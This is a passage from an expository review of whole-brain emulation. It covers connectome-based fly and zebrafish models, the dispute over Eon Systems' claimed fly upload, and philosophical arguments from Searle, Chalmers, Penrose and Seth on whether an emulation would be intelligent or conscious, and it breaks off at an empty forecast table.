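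Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Activating an inhibitory neuron in a silent network has no effect, because there is no activity to suppress. This probably explains why the model was wrong about an inhibitory cell type named Phantom, whose activation makes real flies extend the proboscis. The model was also wrong about a type named Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides, small proteins that can act more slowly and over longer distances than ordinary neurotransmitters. When they blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides only in Usnea neurons, the flies behaved as if those neurons had been silenced.

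All of these predictions concern short chains of cause and effect, from a taste or touch to a movement. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, fewer than 0.4% of the model. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate and warn that it may predict precise timing poorly. Flies usually respond to sugar in the same way because evolution built the response into their wiring. Mineault notes that learning determines much more of the function of the mammalian cortex. A method that predicts a fly's reflexes might therefore be worse at predicting a person's opinions.

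### Adding a task to the wiring

A second fly model uses training to fill in the unknown settings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types that help a fly detect motion. The connectome determined which neurons connect, and through how many synapses. The researchers reduced more than a million unknowns to 734 by assuming that all neurons of one type have the same electrical properties and that synapses between the same two types have the same strength. They used deep learning to adjust these values until the network could detect motion in video clips, without training it on any recordings of fly neurons.

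They trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points. The ten versions that were best at detecting motion matched most of the measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, some neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32 cell types in which researchers had measured this preference. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the first neurons in the fly's visual system that respond to motion in particular directions.

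Removing either the detailed wiring or the training made the predictions worse. Models with the correct wiring but random settings predicted the preferences for light and dark correctly but predicted direction poorly. Models that were trained on the task but included only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

Degeneracy appeared here as well. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 models it did the same, in some it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. All the models had the same wiring, and the upward group's average error on the task was only 0.4% lower than the downward group's. But the downward models also had the wrong preferences for light and dark in two of the cell types that feed into T4. Recording either type in a living fly would have been enough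 to rule these models out, which suggests that a few well-chosen recordings may replace many others.

Lappalainen and colleagues also investigated when the approach should work. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies that shared only the originals' wiring to do the same task. When each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, neuron activity in the copies and the originals had a median correlation of 0.85. When neurons connected to 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. If the copies also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9. This is encouraging because a human neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, and the size of a synapse gives some indication of its strength.

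The right training task for a model of a human brain is less clear. Motion detection is a well-defined task with a correct answer, and neuroscientists already knew that these cells do it. Nobody can specify an equivalent task for the parts of the brain that plan a career or hold a grudge. A modeller could train the whole network to talk like a person, but the training itself might then produce intelligence, as it does in language models, and the modeller could not tell how much the wiring had contributed.

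### Did anyone upload a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. In a post on X titled *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The post lists Hanson, Sandberg and Konrad Kording among the company's advisers. Philip Shiu, whose model controls the fly, is now Eon's head of engineering.

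Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful and describes the project as an integration of models that others had already published. The table summarises where the parts came from.

| Part of the virtual fly | Source |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' model, wired from the connectome |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model, with little effect on what the fly does |
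| Links from the senses to the brain | Known sensory neurons, with strengths chosen partly by hand |
| Choice of action | Activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body |
| Movements of the legs | Controllers that learned to imitate real flies |
| Nerve cord | Missing |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a fly |

The brain model and the virtual body run alternately in steps of 15 milliseconds. When the virtual leg touches sugar, for example, the program activates the taste neurons, runs the brain model for one step, and checks a few chosen outputs. It treats activity in one pair of neuron types as "turn", in another type as "walk forward", and in MN9 as "eat". The controllers then produce the movement, so the brain model never calculates how to place the six legs. A real fly does this with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, which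 FlyWire did not map.

In 2024, Shiu's team found that predictions from a model with no body were 91% accurate. Eon's technical account gives no separate score for the embodied fly, so the number in Andregg's post appears to come from the older model.

The most damaging criticism is that the video would look much the same without the connectome. The Substack essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the brain with a short script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body trained to walk can turn even badly timed signals into convincing steps. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, would judge a copy mainly by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the living animal's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular.

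Bing Wen Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington made the same point in *The digital sphinx*, a preprint posted soon after Eon's announcement. They connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in this way might make the fly walk.

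The comparison with Eon's fly is inexact. In the sphinx, a trained network between the brain and the body did all the learning and could use almost any signal. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon describes choosing the links by hand, from neurons known to cause the same actions in real flies. Scrambling the wiring would therefore probably stop Eon's fly from feeding, as it did in Shiu's earlier test, but Eon has not published that control for the embodied fly. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked Brunton's team for a similar control, with shuffled and random networks, and one pointed out that a worm's circuits already produce rhythms that could help with walking.

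This evidence does not justify calling the virtual fly an "upload". The connectome selects among a few actions, which is an achievement, but Shiu's model could already do most of that in 2024. The virtual fly has no hunger, cannot learn, and does not fly, court or escape. Shiu told The Transmitter that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, a private adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg has since argued that uploading comes in different levels, but if this fly counts as a partial upload, so does nearly every earlier model with some real wiring.

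A better test is now possible because the newest fly connectomes include the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome (2026)* finds that the neurons controlling each part of the body are influenced mostly by sensors in that same part, through local loops. The brain's commands link and supervise these loops. Eon's model, in which a few brain neurons steer a ready-made body, leaves out most of this system.

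Amateurs began experimenting with the new male connectome within weeks of its release in 2026, and posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been trained on one song and could not play others.

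### Forecasting a fish's brain

Videos of behaviour are easy to misjudge, so some researchers test models on the activity of neurons instead. The team behind the larval zebrafish connectome released one such test, ZAPBench, in 2025. It uses the team's two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one fish, which saw nine kinds of visual scene while a microscope scanned its whole brain about once a second. A model gets either the last 4 scans or the last 256 and must predict the next 32, which cover about half a minute. The score is the average difference between the predicted and actual brightness of each neuron. The researchers kept one kind of scene out of the training data to test whether models could predict activity during an unfamiliar one.

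The best published results come from a model that predicts the whole three-dimensional video. Most other models first reduce the recording to one activity trace per neuron, which loses information about where the neurons are. Alexander Immer and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 that their video model outperformed this approach, which suggests that nearby activity helps with forecasting. The video model is still a simulation rather than an emulation, because it contains no information about synapses.

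Once the same fish's connectome is finished, researchers can compare forecasts made with and without the wiring. No such comparison appears to have come out by December 2026. Lappalainen and colleagues' results suggest the wiring should help, at least in circuits with a known task.

The connectome might help less than people expect. At one scan a second, the recordings capture the slow rise and fall of calcium but miss individual spikes. Much of that slow signal may be predictable from the neurons' activity a few seconds earlier. If the connectome barely improved the score, that could mean that wiring matters little or that the test was too coarse to show its value. The new scenes, and experiments that stimulate particular neurons, would be better tests, because past activity is a poor guide to how neurons respond to them.

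### Learning, moods and glia

None of the fly or worm models described here can form a lasting memory, because their synapses are fixed. A real fly that gets an electric shock while smelling an odour learns to avoid that odour. Dopamine released during the shock weakens particular synapses in the mushroom body, a part of the brain. Eon's simulated fly would respond to the odour in the same way however many shocks it received.

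A network with fixed synapses can still remember something briefly by keeping neurons active, but the memory disappears when the activity stops. Flies track which way they are facing with a ring of neurons, where a bump of activity moves around as the fly turns. Shiu and colleagues mention an earlier model, similar to theirs, that reproduced this compass.

The closest human comparison is Henry Molaison, who lost most of both hippocampi in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. He could hold a conversation and solve problems, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. His intelligence remained roughly normal, which suggests that a human emulation with poor memory could still reason. An emulation with every synapse frozen would be worse off than Molaison, though, because the synapses in the rest of his brain kept changing and he could still learn new physical skills. Such an emulation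 would be of little use for research that takes longer than a conversation.

The models also leave out moods and needs. Eon Systems notes that a living fly responds differently to the same taste or sight depending on hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience. Hormones and neuromodulators carry much of this information. Modellers could add these chemicals as extra settings, but someone would have to measure which neurons respond to each one and how.

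Glia may also do some of the computing. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues placed larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. After enough failed attempts, the fish gave up for a while. Glial activity built up as the failures accumulated, and the fish gave up less when the researchers disabled these cells. A simulated fish with every neuron but no glia might therefore keep swimming indefinitely.

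Schons argues that any workable emulation must include hormones or similar modulators, certain non-neuronal cells, and plasticity, as well as the wiring and accurate neurons. No existing model has all of them.

### How much detail a working copy could do without

People disagree about whether such details are essential or can mostly be approximated. One argument for approximation is that brains already work despite noise. Synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, and neurons die throughout life, yet people can still think. Some patients have recovered remarkably well after losing large pieces of brain to strokes or surgery. Two healthy crabs can also have quite different neural settings and digest their food equally well, which is an example of degeneracy. Shiu's model left out nearly every detail of its neurons and still predicted a fly's feeding reflexes.

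Those who think that detail matters can point to drugs. A small dose of a sedative such as diazepam, which slightly strengthens one type of inhibitory receptor, can leave a person unable to remember the next few hours. Drugs that block the same receptors can cause seizures, and in both cases the wiring stays the same. So brains can be quite sensitive to a small error that affects every synapse of one kind, even when they tolerate the loss of many individual cells. An emulation is more likely to have the first sort of error, because a modeller who gets the rule for one type of synapse wrong gets it wrong throughout the brain.

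A living brain also tolerates damage partly because it can repair and adjust itself. Stroke patients relearn skills as the remaining tissue changes, and neurons that become too active or too quiet can compensate by altering their own channels and synapses, a process called homeostatic plasticity. An emulation without this process would lose some of the robustness that makes approximation look safe. But if modellers could work out its rules, they might not need to get all the starting values right, because the emulation could correct some of its own errors.

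The 6502 microprocessor is a useful comparison because its wiring diagram was enough to reproduce its behaviour. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how hobbyists dissolved the chip's packaging, photographed its circuits through a microscope, and traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation built from this complete connectome ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

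Jonas and Kording then treated the chip as a brain. They removed one transistor at a time, much as Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons, and checked which games still started. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of a similar number made no difference, and removing any one of the rest affected only one or two games. The transistors that affected only Donkey Kong carry out basic operations that happen to matter more for that game, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

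The chip is an encouraging example for anyone who only wants to build an emulation, because the hobbyists copied it without needing a theory of how it runs Donkey Kong. But the experiment also shows that tolerance of damage can be misleading, since a transistor that makes no difference to three games may be essential to a fourth. Similarly, a biological detail that doesn't affect a fly's feeding may matter for learning or sleep.

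The chip's wiring was enough because transistors follow simple rules that engineers already knew. A fly has thousands of types of neuron, and for most of them nobody has measured how a living cell turns its inputs into outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worm, fish or fly to find out which details a model can omit without changing its behaviour.

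## Whether reproducing neural function would be enough for intelligence

Suppose this research succeeds, and an emulation of an adult engineer is running with every biological detail that affects her behaviour. Her employers ask for a faster memory chip, and after some months she produces a design, as the original engineer would have done. The chip would work, though people could still disagree about whether she understood the design, whether it felt like anything to be her while she worked on it, and whether she was the person whose brain the technicians scanned.

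An accurate emulation might therefore behave intelligently even if it lacked understanding, consciousness or the identity of the original person. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares cognitive performance, so it requires only the behaviour. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also distinguishes intelligence, which he treats as what a system can do, from consciousness, which he treats as whether it feels like anything to be that system.

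The philosopher John Searle held that a machine could produce perfect outputs without having any cognitive states, so he would presumably have refused to call it an intellect. That is mostly a dispute about the word "intellect", and it does not affect how well the machine could design chips. Seth raises the more substantial possibility that some forms of intelligence require consciousness. If they do, an unconscious machine would fail at some tasks, and people could see it fail. An emulation that did everything the engineer could do would either be conscious or show that those tasks did not require consciousness.

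Most people who expect an emulation to have a mind rely on functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it a mental state, whatever material fills that role. On this view, pain is the state that injuries usually cause and that makes people wince, complain and avoid further injury. Computational functionalism adds that running the right computation is enough to have the mental state. Someone could accept functionalism but reject this addition because they think only certain materials can fill some of the roles.

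### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) is the best-known attack on computational functionalism. Its immediate target was a group of programs from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story never states this. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" claimed that such programs literally understood the story.

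Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back other symbols, and his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

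Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. This answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, no process inside him can. Chalmers rejects that assumption in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He writes that if the memorised system had experiences, we would have no more reason to expect the man to share them than to expect him to share those of an ant that crawled into his skull.

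The reply that bears most directly on emulation came from Berkeley and MIT. Its supporters asked Searle to imagine a program that simulates the actual firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. They argued that if the program understood nothing, then neither did the Chinese speaker. Searle first remarked that this was an odd proposal from believers in strong AI, who supposedly thought that understanding the mind didn't require studying the brain. The remark doesn't apply to people who want to emulate brains, because they don't claim this.

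Searle's main answer was to replace the room with water pipes. A man follows an English rulebook that tells him which valves to open and close. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and the right answers come out. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understood Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the formal pattern of neuron firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

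The scale of these examples makes intuitions about them hard to trust. Carlsmith's central estimate is that matching a brain takes about 10^15 operations for each second of thought. A man doing one operation a second without rest would need about 32 million years to simulate one second. To do it in his head, he would also have to memorise the states of more than 100 trillion synapses. Searle could say that speed and memory make no difference in principle, but his argument depends on the intuition that nothing in the room understands. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, notes that it seems just as strange that 10^11 neurons produce conscious experience, although they do.

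Searle's argument also gives no reason to doubt that an emulation would behave intelligently. He assumed perfect outputs in his examples, and he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He accepted that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denied that a machine could understand anything merely because it ran the right program.

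### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

Searle also argued that we should no more expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than expect a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". Critics of machine minds have repeated this comparison ever since. A simulation of lactation likewise produces no milk. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, compares the mind to a furnace. A computer can simulate the furnace's causal structure, but the simulation does not physically heat anything.

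Some things do happen when a computer simulates them, however. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds and that an emulated Atari console really lets people play Adventure. The hobbyists' simulated 6502 also ran real video games.

Chalmers offers a general test for telling the two groups apart. He calls a property an organisational invariant if a system keeps it through every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among the system's parts. Flying is not one, because an aeroplane can have the same internal organisation while parked on the ground. Being a tube of toothpaste is not one either, because peanut butter could replace the toothpaste without changing the tube's organisation. Addition is one, because anything with the right organisation can add. Searle's comparison is therefore inconclusive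 until someone shows whether thinking is an organisational invariant, like addition, or not, like rain.

It seems fairly clear that reproducing neural function would be enough for intelligence. An emulated engineer would produce a real chip design, because a design is information and is equally useful whether a brain or a program produced it. A simulated storm, by contrast, produces only simulated water. Seth largely agrees, writing that because intelligence is about doing, a sufficiently accurate simulation may count as the real thing. He does not extend this to consciousness. Some people argue that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person in it, but he replies that this assumes a simulated person can feel anything.

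Searle also argued that programs contain only syntax (rules for handling symbols) and no semantics, or meaning. Chalmers answers that this confuses a program with a machine running it. A program on paper is a list of symbols, but in a running computer, voltages affect one another much as neurons do. He also holds that a machine counts as running a program only if it would move from any state the program allows to the correct next one, including states that never come up. Playing back a recording of every spike in the engineer's brain would reproduce the right sequence but fail this standard, because the recording could not respond to a new question.

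An emulation would pass, but its physical organisation would still differ from a brain's. On a GPU, each simulated neuron is a record in memory, and the same circuits update millions of these records in turn. Seth cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that a system's parts must play their roles through causal powers of their own, and that the parts of current neural network models do not. If Shiller is right, a neuromorphic machine with a separate circuit for every neuron might be a better candidate for consciousness than a cluster of GPUs running the same emulation, although the engineer would produce the same designs on either.

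### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's 1995 paper contains the most influential argument that an accurate copy would be conscious. It takes the opposite view as its starting point and tries to show that this has implausible consequences:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious brain could have exactly the same functional organisation and yet experience nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn the brain into the copy gradually, by replacing each neuron with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The patient's behaviour would never change.
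3. At some point the patient's experience would have to disappear, either suddenly or by fading away.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this.
5. If it faded, a patient halfway through would have faint experiences and sincerely describe them as vivid, although nothing was wrong with the patient's reasoning.
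6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy is probably conscious.

Chalmers imagines a patient named Joe who is halfway through having his neurons replaced by chips. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only pale pink and murky brown, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge. Searle had described a worse case, in which the patient realises that he is going blind, tries to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's head corresponds to the new belief that he is going blind, because the surviving neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

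A second version concerns the copy's experiences. If a silicon brain saw blue where a human brain saw red, then somewhere in the series, replacing a tenth of the brain would change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth alongside the original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make a red apple look blue to the patient, then red again, but the patient would never notice, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that an attentive person could miss such a change.

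Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that a rational person could be completely wrong about their own experience. He argues that if what reaches the front of the brain is exactly the same, introspection might well miss a real difference in experience. Seth reports a similar objection from the philosopher Ned Block, that the argument begs the question against anyone who thinks it matters what a brain is made of. Psychologists have also found that people often fail to notice large changes in a scene in front of them. These objections weaken Chalmers's argument without defeating it. He offered it as a plausibility argument, not a proof, and people who reject it still have to accept that a rational person could be so wrong.

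The more important weakness for anyone trying to build an emulation is the assumption that a chip could respond exactly as a neuron does. Seth draws on Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who doubt this. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which links its firing to its metabolism. An emulation would avoid the detection problem because it can calculate how a simulated gas spreads. But someone would have to measure the rules governing these processes, and simulating them would require more computation.

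Chalmers replies that if silicon cannot perform a neuron's function, no silicon copy with the right organisation exists, and his conclusion does not apply. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which only systems made of neurons, glia and similar cells can be conscious. So the argument gives a reason to think that an emulation would be conscious if it behaved correctly, but no reason to think that it would behave correctly.

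The thought experiment also doesn't settle whether the emulation would be the same person. It involves a single patient whose brain changes a little at a time. In practice, technicians would have to scan a dead brain, and they could then start 1,000 copies. Once the copies lead separate lives, they are 1,000 different people, so they cannot all be strictly identical to the original. In *Would you upload yourself?*, Blackford raises the possibility that a mind running on a computer "might even be yours". What people believe about this might affect how many volunteer, because those who expect to wake up as the emulation have more reason to offer their brains than those who expect a stranger with their memories to wake up instead.

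### Penrose and uncomputable thought

Unlike Searle, the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer could behave exactly like a person. In 1989 he argued that some human thinking is not computable, meaning that no program could reproduce it, however fast the computer. If he is right, an emulated person would be worse than the original at some kinds of reasoning, most likely in mathematics.

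His argument, similar to one the philosopher John Lucas had made in 1961, uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent formal system F, meaning a set of axioms and rules that can express basic arithmetic and never produces a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F could prove G, F would be inconsistent. F therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. The argument then supposes that some program captures everything a human mathematician could ever establish, and that F is the corresponding formal system. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. She has then established something that F cannot prove, so F does not capture everything she can establish.

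The mistake is to claim that she can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional itself. To know that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, and Chalmers sees no reason to believe that people can work this out for every formal system. Experts have been wrong about much simpler ones. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. People also hold inconsistent beliefs, and Gödel's theorem places no such limit on an inconsistent system.

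An emulation's program would calculate voltages and synaptic strengths rather than prove theorems, and the emulated person's opinions about mathematics would result from those calculations. She could guess, make mistakes and correct them later, as the original person did. The rules for the voltages could be consistent even if she was wrong about arithmetic.

If thought is uncomputable, some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable too. Penrose suggested that this process involves quantum gravity, for which physicists do not yet have an established theory. Chalmers calls this a speculation without supporting arguments, and writes that there is every reason to think that the low-level laws of physics are computable. Other critics doubt that delicate quantum states could survive in a brain long enough to influence a neuron. Nothing neuroscientists have observed so far requires Penrose's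 idea, but an emulation could test it. If an emulation that was accurate in every known respect still could not do mathematics like the original brain, his proposal would deserve much more attention.

### Continuous signals and chaos

A more ordinary worry about computability is that voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary smoothly, while a digital computer stores each number to a limited number of digits and moves forward in steps. Seth includes continuous and chaotic processes among those that a digital computer can often only approximate. In a chaotic system, even a very good approximation soon becomes inaccurate.

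Suppose small errors in a simulated brain double every 10 milliseconds. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is accurate to about 16 decimal digits, so a typical rounding error is about one part in 10^16. After 53 doublings, or roughly half a second, the error would be as large as the signal. Another ten digits of precision would delay this by only a third of a second. At that rate, no practical computer could keep an emulation in step with the original brain for even a minute.

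Chalmers answers that an emulation need not match the brain this closely, on the same grounds as Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard for emulation. The brain's own noise is much larger than such rounding errors, so the emulation need only do what the person might have done "had background noise been a little different". Such a difference could change when the engineer has her best idea without making her less intelligent.

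This answers the problem of chaos convincingly, but only for errors that behave like noise. Random errors in different synapses partly cancel out, while errors in the same direction add up. If a neuron averages the signals from 10,000 synapses that each vary independently by 20%, the average varies by only 20% / √10,000 = 0.2%. A modelling mistake that made every synapse 1% too strong would be undetectable against the noise in a single synapse, but it would be five times as large as the noise in the average. Engineers would therefore have to compare the emulation's errors with the noise in whole cells and circuits as well as in individual synapses.

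Evolution may also have used physical details that an engineer would dismiss as irrelevant. Seth describes experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used an evolutionary algorithm to find useful configurations for FPGA chips. Some winning designs depended on how close certain components were to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. A simulation of only the circuits' logic would have missed part of how they worked. Brains could also depend on such details, though probably less on exact conditions, because they have had to keep working through fevers, injuries and poor diets.

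### A body, a world and a past

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also argued against AI, on different grounds, in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He claimed that human expertise depends mainly on fast, intuitive judgement that nobody could capture in formal rules. An experienced driver, for example, brakes without consulting a list of principles. This was a strong criticism of AI at the time, because most programs worked by manipulating explicit statements about the world.

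Dreyfus's criticisms of AI built on explicit rules do not apply in the same way to an emulation. Chalmers points out that they largely do not affect other kinds of computation, including systems whose only rules describe simple units such as neurons. Nobody would have to write down what an engineer knows about chips. Her hunches would come from the same learned connections as in her brain, if the scan had captured them. Dreyfus himself accepted that simulating a brain was possible in principle.

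An emulation also starts with what the original brain learned, an advantage over an AI that starts with nothing. The engineer's brain already holds the results of decades spent living in a body, handling objects and talking to people. But once emulated, she would still need a substitute for the body and world she had lost. Researchers who study embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on a constant exchange between the brain, the body and its surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether emulating the brain is enough or the whole body must be included.

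People paralyzed from the neck down can still do demanding intellectual work, so an adult evidently does not need working limbs to think. But their brains still receive hormones and signals from the heart and gut. In Seth's account, emotions depend on the brain's predictions about the state of the body, and those predictions mainly help keep the body alive. An emulation that received no such signals, or the same ones all day, might behave like someone who was ill or had lost all interest in work. A fairly crude simulated body might prevent this, and engineers could test different versions. The need for a body therefore gives engineers more to simulate but does not make the task impossible.

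Some researchers, including the philosopher Tim van Gelder, reject the language of computation altogether and describe the brain, body and environment with differential equations, as a physicist might describe a pendulum. This may well be a better way to explain thinking, but it does not show that computers could not reproduce the behaviour, since they routinely solve differential equations.

### Minds and living matter

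Recent objections have mostly concerned whether a system must be alive. In a 2025 article, Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He took the name from Searle. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reports that a related essay by Seth won the 2025 Berggruen prize for essays in English.

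Seth argues that a brain has no clear boundary between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on different machines. A neuron, by contrast, constantly rebuilds its own parts to stay alive, and this affects when it fires. Seth connects this to predictive processing, the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. He argues that the most basic of these guesses concern the body and help keep it alive, and that conscious experience therefore arises from the organism's efforts to survive.

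Seth also uses the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation. Software that can outlive any particular machine needs continual error correction to keep its 1s and 0s distinct, which uses energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably do not work this way. Seth thinks that if brains compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that performs them. This is a good reason to think that a brain is not an ordinary digital computer, but a weaker reason to think that a digital computer could not reproduce what a brain does, since the computer can use more energy.

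Seth argues that conventional digital AI is unlikely to be conscious, but he does not claim to have shown that a conscious machine is impossible. He is more open to the idea of machine intelligence, though he raises the possibility that some biological abilities can never be adequately simulated. He cites Michael Levin, whose laboratory has shown that cells from frogs and from the human windpipe can assemble themselves into small moving bodies with unexpected abilities. These results show that biologists still have much to learn about cells, but not that a computer could never reproduce what cells do.

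Published replies have mainly challenged Seth's reasons for connecting consciousness with life. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological approach but calls Seth's reliance on predictive processing "probably a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. The commentary *Diverse Intelligence* argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of.

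In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism and finds neither entirely compelling. According to one, computers cannot achieve some crucial kind of functional or behavioural sophistication, perhaps because they have no metabolism. This would matter for superintelligence because even a very detailed emulation would lack some ability that people have. Defenders of this view would need to specify that ability so that researchers could look for it.

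"Biological computationalism", proposed by Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru in December 2025, challenges emulation more directly. In their own summary, Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they accept that brains compute but say that this computation is special. It combines discrete events with continuous change, its levels are inseparable, and the need to save energy shapes all of it. In their phrase, "the algorithm is the substrate". They do not insist on living tissue, and they accept that digital systems can become more capable. Their main claim is that a conscious machine might need a new kind of hardware.

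A simulation can combine discrete events with continuous change, as even the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron model does with its discrete spikes and continuous voltage. An emulation could also include the brain's energy supply as additional variables. The claim that the brain's levels are inseparable is a more serious objection, because it contradicts the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom say emulation requires. If no level of detail were enough, an emulation would fail to reproduce the brain's behaviour as well as its experience, although Milinkovic and Aru do not draw that conclusion.

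The success of Shiu and colleagues' simple fly model suggests that brains have at least partial scale separation, although human reasoning may depend more on fine detail than a fly's reflexes do. Seth describes new mathematical measures of how well a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without knowing its finer details, and neuroscientists could use them to replace some of this argument with data. The blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) asks why consciousness should need special hardware when so many other bodily functions, such as controlling movement, apparently do not.

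In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026), a former AI researcher, argues that software can never be conscious because people can pause, reset and perfectly copy it, while a living thing changes irreversibly with everything that happens to it. Yet Belrose assumes no limit on how intelligent AI could become, and sees nothing to stop it from wiping out humanity and colonising the galaxies. By this reasoning, the emulated engineer would feel nothing, however well she worked. But whether someone can copy a mind may depend only on the available technology. If surgeons learned to restore a living brain to exactly the state it was in the day before, it would be strange to conclude that the patient had never felt anything.

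## Forecasts for human emulation, and whether AI makes the threshold irrelevant

Even people who believe an emulation would think disagree by most of a century about when anyone could build one. In 2005 Kurzweil expected human-level AI in the 2020s or 2030s. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes his plan as brain emulation because he wanted to assemble the AI from models of the brain's regions. The 2008 roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological detail is enough. Sandberg (2014) assigned probabilities to dates in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, and Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists for their estimates in *What are memories made of?*. The table adds two forecasts from 2026.

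| Forecast | What it dates | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
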